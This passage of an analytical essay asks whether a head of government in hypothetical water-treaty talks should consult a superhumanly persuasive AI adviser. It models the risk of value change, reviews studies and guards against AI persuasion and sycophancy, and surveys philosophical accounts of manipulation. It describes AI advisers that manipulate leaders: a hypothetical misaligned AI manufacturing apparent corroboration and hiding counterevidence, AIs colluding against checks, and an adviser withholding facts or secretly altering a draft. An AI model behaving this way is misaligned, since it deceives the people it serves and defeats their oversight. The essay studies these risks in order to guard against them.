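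The judge hasn't made a mistake, but the investigation hasn't made her verdicts any more accurate. Without it, she would have acquitted everyone and been right in 70 cases out of 100. With it, she is right in 30 of the 60 convictions and all 40 acquittals, which is also 70. The prosecutor has doubled his convictions, since a perfect investigation would have produced 30.

The same thing could happen in the river talks. Suppose the head of government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a harsh draft would close the neighbour's ports to her exports, and would choose a generous draft if she thought the chance was at least 50 per cent. An adviser that wanted the generous draft could get her to choose it up to 60 per cent of the time by deciding which studies of the neighbour's politics to commission, even if it reported every result truthfully.

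Persuasive skill cannot raise that figure. A rational listener's belief may go up or down after a report, but its average over all possible reports must equal the belief she started with. In the prosecutor's case, she ends at 0.5 with probability 0.6 and at 0 with probability 0.4, which averages to 0.3. So the chance of bringing her to a threshold cannot exceed her starting belief divided by that threshold. If the judge convicted only at 0.9, no prosecutor could win more than a third of his cases (0.3 ÷ 0.9). Real listeners do worse than a rational listener because they often don't know which studies an adviser considered and decided not to run.

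The model also holds the listener's values fixed. Kamenica and Gentzkow explicitly rule out any influence on what she gets from each outcome, so the judge wants justice as much at the end as at the start. In the river case, the adviser changes an opinion about means, and the listener would drop the generous draft if the ports were safe. The model could cover a change of values only for someone who gave some probability to the claim that the farmers matter for their own sake, and who would act on it once that probability passed a threshold. A person who simply doesn't care about the farmers has no such threshold.

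### Why free information can be worth refusing

If the prosecutor's investigation can't make a rational listener worse off, she might as well listen to everyone. I. J. Good, a British statistician, proved a general result of this kind in 1967. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, phrase it as advice to look before you leap whenever looking is free. Looking is free only if the listener gives up nothing to do it, including time and other opportunities.

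Suppose a harsh draft is worth 1 to the head of government if the neighbour gives in and 0 if it walks out. She thinks the two are equally likely. A moderate draft is worth 0.6 either way. If she has to choose now, she takes the moderate draft and gets 0.6. If she can first read an intelligence report that settles what the neighbour will do, she gets 1 half the time and 0.6 the other half, an average of 0.8. If the report were worthless, she could ignore it and still get 0.6.

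The proof generalises this. Expected utility is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. Write *e* for what she might learn and *a* for what she might do:

Σ P(e) × max EU(a given e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × EU(a given e)

On the left, she picks the best action for each thing she might learn, while on the right she picks one action in advance and keeps it whatever the truth turns out to be. Choosing case by case can't do worse on average, because she could choose the same action in every case.

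The theorem depends on several assumptions, and philosophers have found cases where those assumptions fail. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Wolfgang Schwarz describes someone who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and can first learn who the novel's villain is. Learning this takes no time or effort, but it would spoil the novel.

Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with one hand, sixty possible positions and no markings. Someone who glances at it can tell where the hand is only to within one position on either side. She is offered two bets, one that the position is odd and one that it is even, each of which costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Before she looks, each bet is worth 50 cents to her, so she should buy neither. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of those are even, so the bet on even now seems worth 67 cents, and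 she buys it and loses. The same thing happens at every other position, so looking always loses her 60 cents. The case depends on her being unable to tell exactly what the glance has shown her, which some philosophers think is impossible. It may seem more plausible to someone who has changed their mind during a long conversation and can't say which part changed it.

Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele (2016) show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem also does not carry over to people whose beliefs or desires are imprecise, at least under the existing theories of how such people should decide. A leader who wants "most of the water" but hasn't decided what it is for may be one of them.

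The assumption that matters most for the head of government is that her basic desires don't change, which Schwarz states explicitly when he tries to repair the proof. The same values are used to judge outcomes on both sides of the inequality. If consulting the adviser gives her new values, she will then choose the best action by those values, and that action could be worse by her present values than anything she would have picked in ignorance. She can't count on ignoring what she hears, because she would be using her new values to decide whether to ignore it.

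In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Gregory Wheeler responds to such exceptions generally by arguing that they hide a cost of learning, and that once this cost is counted, the problem is an ordinary trade-off. On this view, Good's theorem still holds, but it doesn't cover a talk that may change her values, because that risk is a cost. It makes little practical difference whether the theorem fails or just doesn't apply, since she has to weigh the risk either way.

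### Whether to consult the adviser

Let a treaty that gives her what she now wants be worth 1, and no treaty 0. Without advice she succeeds with probability 0.5, and with advice 0.7. But there is a chance *q* that the adviser changes her values, in which case she will sign something that is worth only 0.2 by her present values. Consulting pays if

0.7 × (1 − q) + 0.2 × q > 0.5

which simplifies to *q* < 0.4. She should accept a fairly large risk of becoming someone else, as far as the farmers are concerned, in return for a better chance at the water. In general, the highest risk worth taking is the gain from advice divided by the loss from a change:

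highest acceptable q = (value with advice − value without) ÷ (value with advice − value if changed)

| Case | Highest acceptable chance of a change |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.40 |
| Advice raises success to 0.9 | 0.57 |
| The neighbour has an AI adviser too, so without one she succeeds only 0.3 of the time | 0.80 |
| The treaty she would sign after a change is worth nothing to her now | 0.29 |

Whether a leader's opponents use AI advisers makes the biggest difference here. A leader who would happily do without AI may feel she has to consult it once her opponents do, and accept a risk to her values that she would otherwise have refused.

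The simple sum probably makes consulting look too safe. It counts only one treaty, but new values would also affect her next budget and her next war. If she would lose another 0.5, by her present values, through those later decisions, the acceptable risk falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The talks would also need more than one conversation. Ten conversations, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of changing her values, give a 40 per cent chance overall (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40), which is all the risk the original sum allowed. And nobody has measured *q* for a final value, so she would have to guess it. The adviser could offer an estimate, but she would have to decide whether to believe that too.

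All of this assumes that she wants what she now wants, whatever the truth about ethics may be. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that most powerful people are like this. A listener who wants to have correct values would do the sum differently, because a change might be an improvement. Suppose she would value the outcome at 0.9 if her new values were better than her old ones and at 0.2 if they were worse, and let *r* be the probability that a change is for the better. Consulting now pays if

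0.7 × (1 − q) + q × (0.9r + 0.2 × (1 − r)) > 0.5

If *r* is above about 0.43, she should consult the adviser even if it is certain to change her values. If *r* is above about 0.71, she should hope that it does. If she also doubts that her present aims are worth achieving, she should lower the 0.5 and the 0.7, which strengthens the case for consulting.

The likelihood ratio gives a value for *r*. Suppose the claim that the farmers matter starts at 0.3, and her values change only if the speaker convinces her of it. With the human counsellor, the change would be for the better with probability 0.56, so she can talk to him whatever the chance of a change, *q*. With the superhuman adviser, the probability is 0.31, and she should consult it only if *q* is below about 0.71. That limit is looser than the 0.4 for a listener who wants to keep her values, but the adviser is still riskier to learn from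 than the counsellor, because its extra skill makes a change less likely to be for the better.

Good's theorem also applies again to this listener, up to a point. Her deepest aim, to do what is right, stays the same, and the adviser can change only her beliefs about what is right. Free moral information would then be as welcome to her as a free intelligence report. But the theorem also requires her to know that she will revise her beliefs correctly. If a brilliant page raises her confidence in a moral claim from 0.3 to 0.9 when it should have raised it only to 0.31, she does not meet that condition, and she may give away water or start a war as a result.

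## How a listener could guard against persuasion, and what each guard costs

A head of government who can't trust herself to judge brilliant advice well can take precautions before she reads it. A guard lowers the chance that the adviser changes her values, but it usually makes the advice less useful. Suppose, as before, that advice raises her chance of a good treaty from 0.5 to 0.7, and that a treaty she signs after a change of values is worth only 0.2 to her now. If the chance of a change is 0.3, consulting the adviser is worth 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.55. A guard that cuts this chance to 0.1 is worth having if she still succeeds at least 59 per cent of the time when her values stay the same, because 0.9 × 0.59 + 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 0.55. She can therefore lose a little over half of what the advice adds to her chance of success and be no worse off than without the guard.

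### Short answers

She could allow the adviser only a few words at a time. Much of AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from how much it writes, and an AI system limited to human length and speed did no better than coached debaters. But those debaters still moved people by 9.7 points, so an adviser under a similar limit could still persuade her. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants rated the restricted AI's arguments about 12 points weaker out of 100 than the unrestricted AI's, but they found the restricted AI 7.5 points more human-like.

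Yes-or-no answers are a much tighter limit, since an adviser can't describe a failed harvest in one word. But the adviser can still steer her choices without changing her values. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one item out of 1,024 (2¹⁰), so if she narrows a thousand draft treaties down to one by asking ten questions, an adviser that favoured the farmers could decide which draft she signs. The answers would also come without reasons that she could check.

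The main drawback is that she has to know what to ask. The idea of paying for better irrigation downstream came from the adviser. She would never reach it through closed questions unless she had already thought of it.

A less drastic guard is to limit the subjects the adviser may discuss. Velez and colleagues told a chatbot to argue about basic income wherever the topic came up naturally, and after five weeks it had done so with only a third of its users. They then put an economics story and some suggested topics on everyone's home screen, and by the end of the eighth week the share had risen to 60 per cent. An adviser that must keep to ports and tariffs will have few natural openings to discuss religion.

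The adviser will have many chances to discuss the farmers, because the treaty is about their river. In another test, Velez and colleagues paid people to talk about social media with a chatbot. Some got a version with hidden instructions to present social media favourably, and their attitudes ended up 0.17 standard deviations more favourable than those of people who got a balanced version. A hidden slant can evidently shift people's attitudes once the conversation is on the relevant subject.

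### Waiting

She could also make it a rule to wait several months after a conversation before acting on any new concern it produced. If AI's effect on political attitudes fades at the steady rate assumed earlier, it halves in about three and a half months and takes a year to fall to a tenth of its original size. A short cooling-off period would do much less, since three-fifths of the effect remained after three weeks in the social media test.

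Few negotiations can wait a year, and waiting only works if she stops discussing the subject with the adviser, since another conversation could renew the effect. She would therefore have to do without its advice on the river for most of the talks. The adviser might also have a good reason to hurry her, such as an election across the border, and she would find it hard to tell this from pressure.

Waiting would be a better guard if bad arguments wore off faster than good ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that AI kept 14 per cent of its original effect and the human persuaders 5 per cent. One might expect the opposite, because attitudes that people form without much thought tend not to last, and AI's long, rapid messages leave little time for thought.

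### Warnings, labels and practice

A short warning is the guard with the best evidence behind it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with an AI system that tried to change their minds. Some first read a warning that such systems can sound confident without being accurate, and that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate. Their views shifted 48 per cent less than those of people who weren't warned, with a margin of error from 37 to 60. Also telling people which way the AI would argue had no detectable further effect.

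The reduction looks smaller in points. People without a warning moved by about 8 points, and the warning reduced that by about 2, which is closer to a quarter than a half. The two averages probably differ because they weight the topics differently. Either way, many people who had read the warning were still open to persuasion a few minutes later.

Other notices have had no detectable effect on persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that the author was an expert AI, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest nothing. The messages moved people by 9.7 points on average. Almost everyone who saw the AI label believed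 it, but the label made no significant difference to how far they moved.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* is more worrying for someone who has an AI system draft her speeches. In two experiments, 2,582 people wrote about public issues with an assistant that suggested ways to finish their sentences, and its suggestions favoured one side. Their views moved towards the assistant's position, and most didn't notice the bias. The suggestions influenced people more when they wrote with them than when they only read them. Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team had warned people before and after the task and that "nothing helped".

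Warnings about flattery had a similar result. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with an AI system instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable. Some saw a banner above the chat throughout, warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. These people trusted it slightly less and found it less objective, but they were about as sure as the others that they had been in the right, and no more willing to apologise. The study can't rule out a small benefit from the warning.

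These results may conflict less than they seem to. A label that names the author gives readers no particular reason to doubt the message. In the study where a warning worked, people were told that the AI might have a motive and then faced an opponent who plainly disagreed with them, so they could see which arguments to discount. Someone who accepts an AI's suggested ending to a sentence, or its kind words about a quarrel, sees no argument to resist. A warning may therefore help the head of government resist an open case for the farmers but do little about the wording the AI suggests for her speeches.

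Practice in answering arguments might protect her better than a warning does. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes such practice for users of AI. It draws on the psychologist William McGuire's 1961 idea that meeting weak versions of an argument builds resistance to stronger ones, as a vaccine does to a disease. A 2010 review of experiments on this idea found that the resistance extended to arguments the training had not covered. Before the adviser arrived, the head of government could practise answering a weak case for the farmers. But she would be training herself to reject the conclusion without having heard the best case for it, and nobody knows whether practice against weak arguments helps against superhuman ones.

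### Other readers

Aides could read the advice first and remove anything that seemed designed to change her aims. If each aide missed one such passage in five, and their mistakes were independent, two aides would both miss only one in twenty-five. But the aides would spend all day reading the adviser's unfiltered prose. They may also be easier to persuade than she is, since in the experiments on power, people who felt powerless usually gave advice more weight. If the adviser persuaded an aide, she would hear the farmers' case from someone she had trusted for years.

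The aides' mistakes may not be independent either. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online essay, describes a hypothetical AI system trying to make a busy politician distrust a longtime human adviser. The politician's chief of staff has noticed the adviser's absences, a think tank has published graphs of his bad advice, and angry constituents are writing in. Much of this apparent confirmation comes from the same AI, because everyone uses it. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI supplies the weakest it can find. Two aides who both ask an AI adviser to summarise its own advice will tend to miss the same passages, and the second aide then adds almost nothing.

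The essay presents scenarios rather than experiments, but its main remedy is sensible. It proposes using AI systems that have conflicting goals and are able to expose each other. A second AI from another company could check every factual claim the adviser makes, which no aide has time to do. The second AI might collude with the first, though the essay does not settle how likely this is. If the two systems disagree, the listener may come to trust one for no good reason, or dismiss the dispute as the kind of error that AI systems make.

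If a critic of moral arguments debates the adviser in front of her about whether the farmers matter, she also has to hear the discussion she wanted to avoid. The critic would protect her values better by deleting the adviser's moral arguments before she saw them, but then the critic, or whoever instructs it, would decide what she may think about. For example, a minister who wanted the water could have it delete the irrigation plan as well.

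All this reading takes time. The essay argues that people who distrust their AI systems will act more slowly than people who trust them, and will lose out. In the river talks, whether the slower side loses out depends on how carefully the neighbour checks the advice it receives.

### Binding a later self

Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The social theorist Jon Elster made the story a standard example of self-commitment. As the philosopher Bruno Verbeek explains Elster's account, a person commits herself by acting now to reduce her later options. The head of government could have parliament pass a law requiring its approval for any treaty that gives away more than 40 per cent of the river. Or she could write down her present aims and ask a colleague to hold her to them.

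*Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) discusses the traditional view that people commit themselves while calm to prevent decisions in a heated moment. This fits the Sirens, whose song stops mattering once the ship has passed. But a change in final values can be calm and last for decades. If the head of government comes to care about the farmers, she may explain why clearly, and her colleague won't be able to say that she is too agitated to think clearly.

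Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, describes a case of this kind. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think he has ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them, and he tells her that he releases her from the promise.

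Most people think that someone of sound mind can always release another person from a promise made to him. Addicts and Ulysses at the mast are exceptions because something clouds their judgement, but the Russian's judgement is clear. Parfit concludes that if his wife believes she is still bound, she must think that the man asking is in some sense not the man she promised. This fits a view of personal identity that Parfit takes seriously, in which a person survives over time through connections of memory, character and intention. These connections can be stronger or weaker, so it can be natural to speak of an earlier and a later self. On this view, the wife is loyal to the young man she married, who is no longer there to release her.

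The case makes it seem reasonable for a person to stand by his present ideals even if he will later reject them. Parfit later supported this by arguing that people can act only on the values they now accept, and that someone who really expected his future ideals to be wiser would in effect have adopted them already. The young Russian expects his future ideals to be worse. So whether the head of government should bind herself depends on whether she regards the change the adviser might cause as corruption or as learning. A listener who isn't sure has a weaker reason to bind herself.

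Readers may side with the young Russian partly because they admire his plan. Suppose instead that a young landowner despises the peasants, fears that a persuasive tutor will make him generous, and has his wife promise never to let him give anything away. If he later begs her to let him feed a starving village, few people would want her to refuse. The head of government is more like this landowner, since she wants to avoid starting to care about farmers.

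In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) objects that the case conflicts with its own principles. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young one had no right to sign away his land, because nobody can bind someone else by a promise. The wife will also have changed over twenty years, so by the same reasoning the promise may no longer bind her. Beck adds that she has arguably become a widow, in which case the document no longer gives her a say. He also notes that a man who loses his socialism keeps most of his memories, projects and traits, so he probably keeps some right to release her. This last point applies strongly to the river case, because a head of government who now cares about some farmers is still recognisably the same person, with the same memories and party.

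*Binding the Self* (2023) defends a different test, on which an earlier instruction has authority over a later one only if it better expresses the values the person still holds at the later time. Suppose the adviser shows the head of government a photograph of a dry well the night before she signs, and she wants to give the water away although her values haven't changed. Her colleague may stop her. But if she has come to care about the farmers, her old instruction no longer expresses her values, and he has no authority to enforce it. On this account, binding can protect her from a passing mood but loses its authority once the adviser has changed her values.

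The colleague would also have to know which had happened. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In the story they have a simple order to follow and can't hear the song. Elster (2000), in an earlier book with the same title, points out that Ulysses put wax in the rowers' ears as well as having himself tied up. The colleague who holds the head of government to her aims should therefore not consult the same adviser. The head of government also needs a colleague she can't dismiss, which is difficult for someone who appoints the whole cabinet.

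A law that binds her also restricts her when her values haven't changed. If the neighbour offers a port in exchange for half the river, she may want to accept for entirely selfish reasons, and she would then have to ask parliament.

### An adviser that leaves ends alone

The simplest guard is to choose an adviser that doesn't argue about ends, and the main developers' published rules suggest that she may already have one. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models lets Claude influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It forbids Claude to exploit psychological weaknesses, and treats influence Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has probably gone wrong. It also treats moralising when nobody has asked as a fault. But Claude should say when a plan looks mistaken,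 and then respect the person's decision.

OpenAI originally went further in its equivalent document, the Model Spec, telling models in May 2024 not to try to change anyone's mind. In February 2025 it replaced this instruction with a rule against steering users in pursuit of the model's own agenda, whether by manipulation, by hiding relevant facts or by stressing some viewpoints over others.

An adviser that followed either set of rules might mention once that the treaty would ruin the farmers, but it would not spend months trying to make the head of government care. The fifth premise of the argument that an adviser would succeed is that its makers build it to try. That premise looks false for these two companies' ordinary products.

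The rules give less protection than this suggests, because they still permit evidence and argument, and AI persuades well with those. The experiments with debaters and canvassers used models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which argued for particular positions because the researchers told them to. Who writes the adviser's instructions therefore matters more than the adviser's general character. Anthropic also says that its constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it, and a government might well be using one of those.

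A chatbot can also start making claims that its users didn't ask about. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began to insert claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The insertions were clumsy enough for users to notice. Velez and colleagues think that a company has to persuade openly to have much effect, and that this makes the persuasion easier for regulators to control and more likely to anger customers.

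Current models have a strong tendency to do the opposite and agree with whoever is using them. An earlier study by some of the researchers who tested the flattery banners found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. Users tend to prefer such models to ones that push back, so developers have a commercial reason to keep them agreeable. Such an adviser would probably accept the head of government's view that the farmers don't count, and never raise the matter again.

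But agreement can change people too. Ibrahim and colleagues cite experiments in which people who discussed a quarrel with a flattering AI became less willing to repair it. If the head of government began with a slight unease about the farmers, an adviser that kept telling her she was being reasonable might remove it. She would then care less about the farmers, and she would be unlikely to notice this change in what she wants, because the adviser would only have said things she was inclined to believe. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models could instead offer several perspectives, or ask questions that help people think a problem through. That might prevent the change, but it would bring the discussion back to her ends.

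If she asked for an adviser that never mentions goals, it couldn't ask whether the water is for cotton or for the growers' incomes, so it might plan a treaty for a goal she doesn't have. It also couldn't tell her that two of her goals conflict.

### Setting a guard in time, and what it keeps out

She has to set up these guards before she can see that she needs them. While the adviser is giving sound advice on tariffs, a rule that delays or shortens that advice has an obvious drawback and no visible benefit. Once the adviser has changed her values, she will see the guard as an obstacle to something that matters. She may never clearly see the danger in between, especially if the change is gradual. And if she wants help designing the guard, she will probably ask the adviser.

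She could at least arrange to find out whether her values change. On the day the adviser arrives, she could write down how much water she would leave the farmers if they could never retaliate, and have someone outside her office ask her again every year. If her answer differed, she would know that something had changed, but not whether the adviser had caused it, and by then she might be glad of the change.

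The other difficulty is that guards stop sound arguments as well as unsound ones. Suppose the superhuman adviser would convince her of a true claim with probability 0.95 and of a false one with probability 0.90. A guard that halves both probabilities lowers them to 0.475 and 0.45. The ratio between them is still 1.06, so her being convinced is no better evidence that a claim is true than it was before. To improve her judgement, a guard would have to block a larger share of false claims than of true ones. An independent check on facts can do this, because the engineer who measures the water table will confirm some claims and refute others. It is not known whether a warning can do the same. Orchinik and Rand leave it to future research whether warnings make people more discerning or just more sceptical.

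A guard that keeps out every moral argument suits a listener who wants only to keep her present values. It is a serious loss for a listener who would like to know if she is wrong, because if the farmers do have a claim to the water, a good guard makes her less likely to find out.

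## When changing someone's mind by argument fails to respect them

Suppose the head of government does nothing to guard her values, and after a year with her adviser she believes the farmers have a claim to the water. Whether the adviser wronged her depends partly on how it changed her mind. If it lied to her, it almost certainly wronged her. If it used only true statements and good arguments, most people would say it had treated her with respect, but several philosophers think an adviser can wrong someone even by arguing honestly.

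### Three accounts of manipulation

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts rational persuasion, which relies on honest argument, with manipulation, which influences people without their full awareness or understanding. Philosophers disagree about what the manipulator does wrong.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), someone who has been rationally persuaded understands how and why her beliefs changed, while someone who has been manipulated feels "played" if she finds out, and can't make sense of her own motives. An adviser would be manipulating the powerful person in this sense if it brought up the farmers only late at night because it had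 noticed that she was easier to sway then.

But some manipulation is open. A mother who tells her son to enjoy his holiday, and adds that she will manage somehow on her own, is guilt-tripping him. He knows what she is doing, and he may cancel the holiday anyway.

A second account covers this case by defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives a similar example, in which someone uses an AI system to guilt-trip a person into donating to charity. The person donates out of guilt, when they should have decided by deliberating.

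The philosopher Moti Gorin has described manipulation that this account misses, because it works through the victim's own reasoning. In his example, James wants Jacques dead, and knows Jacques believes he would have no reason to live if God did not exist. James gives him good arguments against God's existence. Jacques thinks them through, accepts them and kills himself, as James had planned.

The account also counts too much as manipulation. People believe most of what others tell them without consciously deliberating, and few would call this manipulation. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, makes a similar point about companies that enrol staff in a pension scheme by default. An employee who trusts the company can reasonably treat the default as a recommendation and stay in the scheme, even if she never thinks about it.

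Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) holds that beliefs should fit the evidence, desires should fit a person's reasons, and emotions should fit the situation. It defines manipulation as trying to move someone away from these standards, as the manipulator understands them. Iago does this when he gets Othello to believe that Desdemona is unfaithful and to feel a jealousy she has done nothing to deserve. A mother who makes her son feel guilty does it too, if she knows he has no reason to. A preacher who frightens people with a hell he believes in is not manipulating them, because he thinks their fear is appropriate.

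This account has trouble with people who use underhand methods to bring about a good state of mind. Suppose a man is not nearly worried enough about his heart condition. His daughter waits until he is tired and lonely before she mentions the hospital, because he agrees to almost anything in that mood. He ends up as worried as he should be. She hasn't led him away from any of Noggle's standards, but he might well feel manipulated if he found out.

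Noggle's account is also harder to apply to AI, because it depends on what the manipulator thinks and intends. Jones and Bergen note that researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions. Some researchers instead define intent by a system's behaviour or training. One could test the adviser's behaviour by checking whether it mentions failed harvests whenever they are relevant, or only when they are likely to move the head of government.

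### When giving reasons is paternalistic

The definitions used to test AI systems mostly don't count honest argument as manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines rational persuasion as persuasion that relies on transparent goals, respects the person's autonomy, and succeeds only if the evidence survives her scrutiny. In a footnote, the researchers say they are not commenting on when rational persuasion may cause harm.

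Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that changing someone's mind by argument can be a way of treating them like a child. In the main example, Claire has just been accepted by several law schools and several doctoral programmes in philosophy. Her father, Peter, wants her to choose law and doubts that she will consider everything she should. That evening he presents her with income statistics, job prospects and testimonials about both professions, and makes his preference plain. She has a month to decide, and nothing she could say would change his mind.

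As Galley (2026) sets out in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Tsai thinks rational persuasion is paternalistic if it meets three conditions:

1. The persuader acts out of distrust in the other person's ability to gather and weigh evidence in a way that serves her own well-being.
2. The persuader conveys this distrust, directly or indirectly.
3. The persuader intrudes on her deliberation, and so prevents the independent engagement with reasons that she needs if the decision is to be her own.

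Tsai distinguishes between pressure from a reason and pressure from the person who gives it. Lawyers' higher pay is a reason for Claire to study law, whoever mentions it. But when her father mentions it on the evening she gets her offers, she also faces pressure from him. Law may be the better choice, and choosing it may be rational, but she has lost the chance to work out for herself what each life would mean to her.

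McKenna extends the point to a doctor who argues at length for a medical device to a patient. The arguments are good, but the doctor doesn't have the patient's condition, so he can say little about what living with the device is like. The doctor also decides which treatments the patient can get. McKenna concludes that a persuader can infringe someone's autonomy even when that person changes their mind rationally.

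Davis (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees with Tsai that giving reasons can be objectionable but disagrees about why. Davis thinks it is wrong when it goes against the person's will, not because it makes her life less valuable. The two explanations give different results if the example changes. If Claire had asked her father to bring her everything he could find that evening, he would not have acted against her will, even if his statistics crowded out her own thinking. If she had asked him to stay out of it, tactfully giving her a single article would have gone against her will, although it would hardly have disturbed her deliberation.

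Bondy (2024), in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, replies that Tsai's central case falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion. Galley's analysis of the case supports this. The father overwhelms Claire with evidence, speaks with an air of authority, and won't listen to her. He could instead have thought only that she might have missed one useful article, offered it with some humility, and been willing to learn from her. He would still have distrusted her judgement a little, shown that distrust, and entered into her deliberation, but nobody would mind. Galley concludes that Tsai's conditions come in degrees, and that anyone who tries to persuade another person must distrust her reasoning slightly, because otherwise they would have nothing to add to it.

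This is a good defence of argument between people who can walk away from each other, but it is less convincing for McKenna's doctor, who could be modest and open-minded but would still control the patient's treatment.

### How silence can be disrespectful

Galley thinks that avoiding an argument with someone can be disrespectful. In one case Galley discusses, a professor named David is on his way to lecture on vaccine misinformation when he meets Rebecca, a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. He has the evidence ready, but he decides that she is incapable of weighing it and says nothing. Galley argues that this is paternalistic because David keeps quiet out of distrust in her judgement and substitutes his own opinion of her abilities for it. In Galley's view, David has come to see her as something to be managed. He should instead assume that she has made a mistake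 that evidence might correct, and offer her his reasons.

On this view, giving someone moral reasons recognises her as a person who can respond to them. An adviser that thought the head of government could not care about strangers might stop reasoning with her and add a provision for the farmers' water to the draft treaty without telling her. That would show her less respect than telling her she was wrong.

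However, Galley's view does not oblige the adviser to argue with her. David is at fault because he keeps quiet out of distrust, and Galley does not object to people who avoid an argument for other reasons. If the adviser says nothing about morality because she asked it not to, it isn't implying that she couldn't follow the argument.

Galley also considers persuaders who offer reasons but leave no room for a reply, like someone who tells a friend to stop arguing and just think about it. The persuader expects the friend to understand his reasons, so she can still judge them for herself. But the exchange isn't reciprocal, because he wants her to take his reasons seriously and won't take hers seriously.

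### Choosing which truths to tell

Even a persuader who says nothing false has to decide what to leave out. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against her position. She thinks he would be wrong to do so, and she avoids mentioning them.

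Breakey calls this rational manipulation and defines it by five conditions. The persuader is trying to convince a listener of a claim, and she sincerely believes that the claim is true and justified. She knows of something true that he might take as important evidence against the claim. She withholds it because she fears it would mislead him, and he has no compelling reason to expect her to do so.

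Breakey thinks Anna wrongs Bob in three ways. He did not consent to hear only part of what she knows. She relies on her own reasoning instead of engaging with his. And she interferes with his authority over his own life. Breakey argues that even demonstrably superior reasoning gives nobody a right to rule another person's thoughts. Bob may also abandon his new belief when he learns the missing facts, and then stop trusting Anna about everything else.

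In the river case, suppose the neighbour loses a fifth of its water through leaking canals. The adviser thinks the leaks don't justify leaving families without water, but it suspects the head of government would use them as an excuse. Never mentioning the leaks for that reason would be rational manipulation.

Breakey doesn't object to a persuader who puts her best points first, or who leaves out the rest for lack of time. But in long or repeated discussions, the persuader eventually has a chance to mention the evidence she left out. An adviser that talks with a head of government every day soon reaches that point. Lawyers and salespeople might say in their defense that people expect them to argue one side, but the adviser can't. It is more like the best friend who sells cars in Breakey's example, whose advice seems to come from a friend and not a salesperson.

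A persuader can also mislead by leaving out arguments on his own side. Mitchell (2024), in *A Too Intimate Internet*, describes a politician who campaigns only with sound, evidence-based arguments, but uses data about voters to show each one only the arguments likely to convince her. Mitchell thinks the politician breaks the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers should be as informative as the conversation requires. Someone who directs a driver to the station without mentioning that the road is one-way in the other direction breaks the same rule, though he says nothing false. Each voter assumes that the politician has shown her what he stands for, but she has seen only the part chosen for her. He can't plead that he had to be brief, because he sends each voter the same few arguments again and again.

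McKenna quotes a definition of rational persuasion by Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas, who have argued that such persuasion can be wrongful online. The persuader must bring someone to adopt an attitude only by giving reasons for it, the person must adopt it because of those reasons, and the persuader must intend all of this. The politician meets this definition, but that does not guarantee that he has treated the voters well. Marin (2024) instead blames the setting, in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*. If the adviser also summarises her newspapers and drafts her briefings, it supplies much of the environment in which she judges its arguments, even though their private conversations are nothing like a hostile comment thread.

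### Beliefs that people need

Marshall argues in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* that persuasion can be disrespectful even when the persuader leaves nothing out. "Prima facie" means that the persuasion is disrespectful unless something removes or outweighs the disrespect. Marshall discusses beliefs that people hold on to largely for personal reasons, such as keeping their friends, and that they or their friends take as a sign of good judgement. Many political beliefs seem to be like this.

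Someone who wants to change such a belief can deal with the personal reasons for it in three ways. He can ignore them, which is insensitive because he may cause the other person to lose a community without considering it. He can tell her that she believes this only to stay on good terms with her friends, which is uncivil. Or he can quietly work around them, which is often the kindest and most effective approach. But this treats her needs as tools for changing her mind, and Marshall considers it manipulative.

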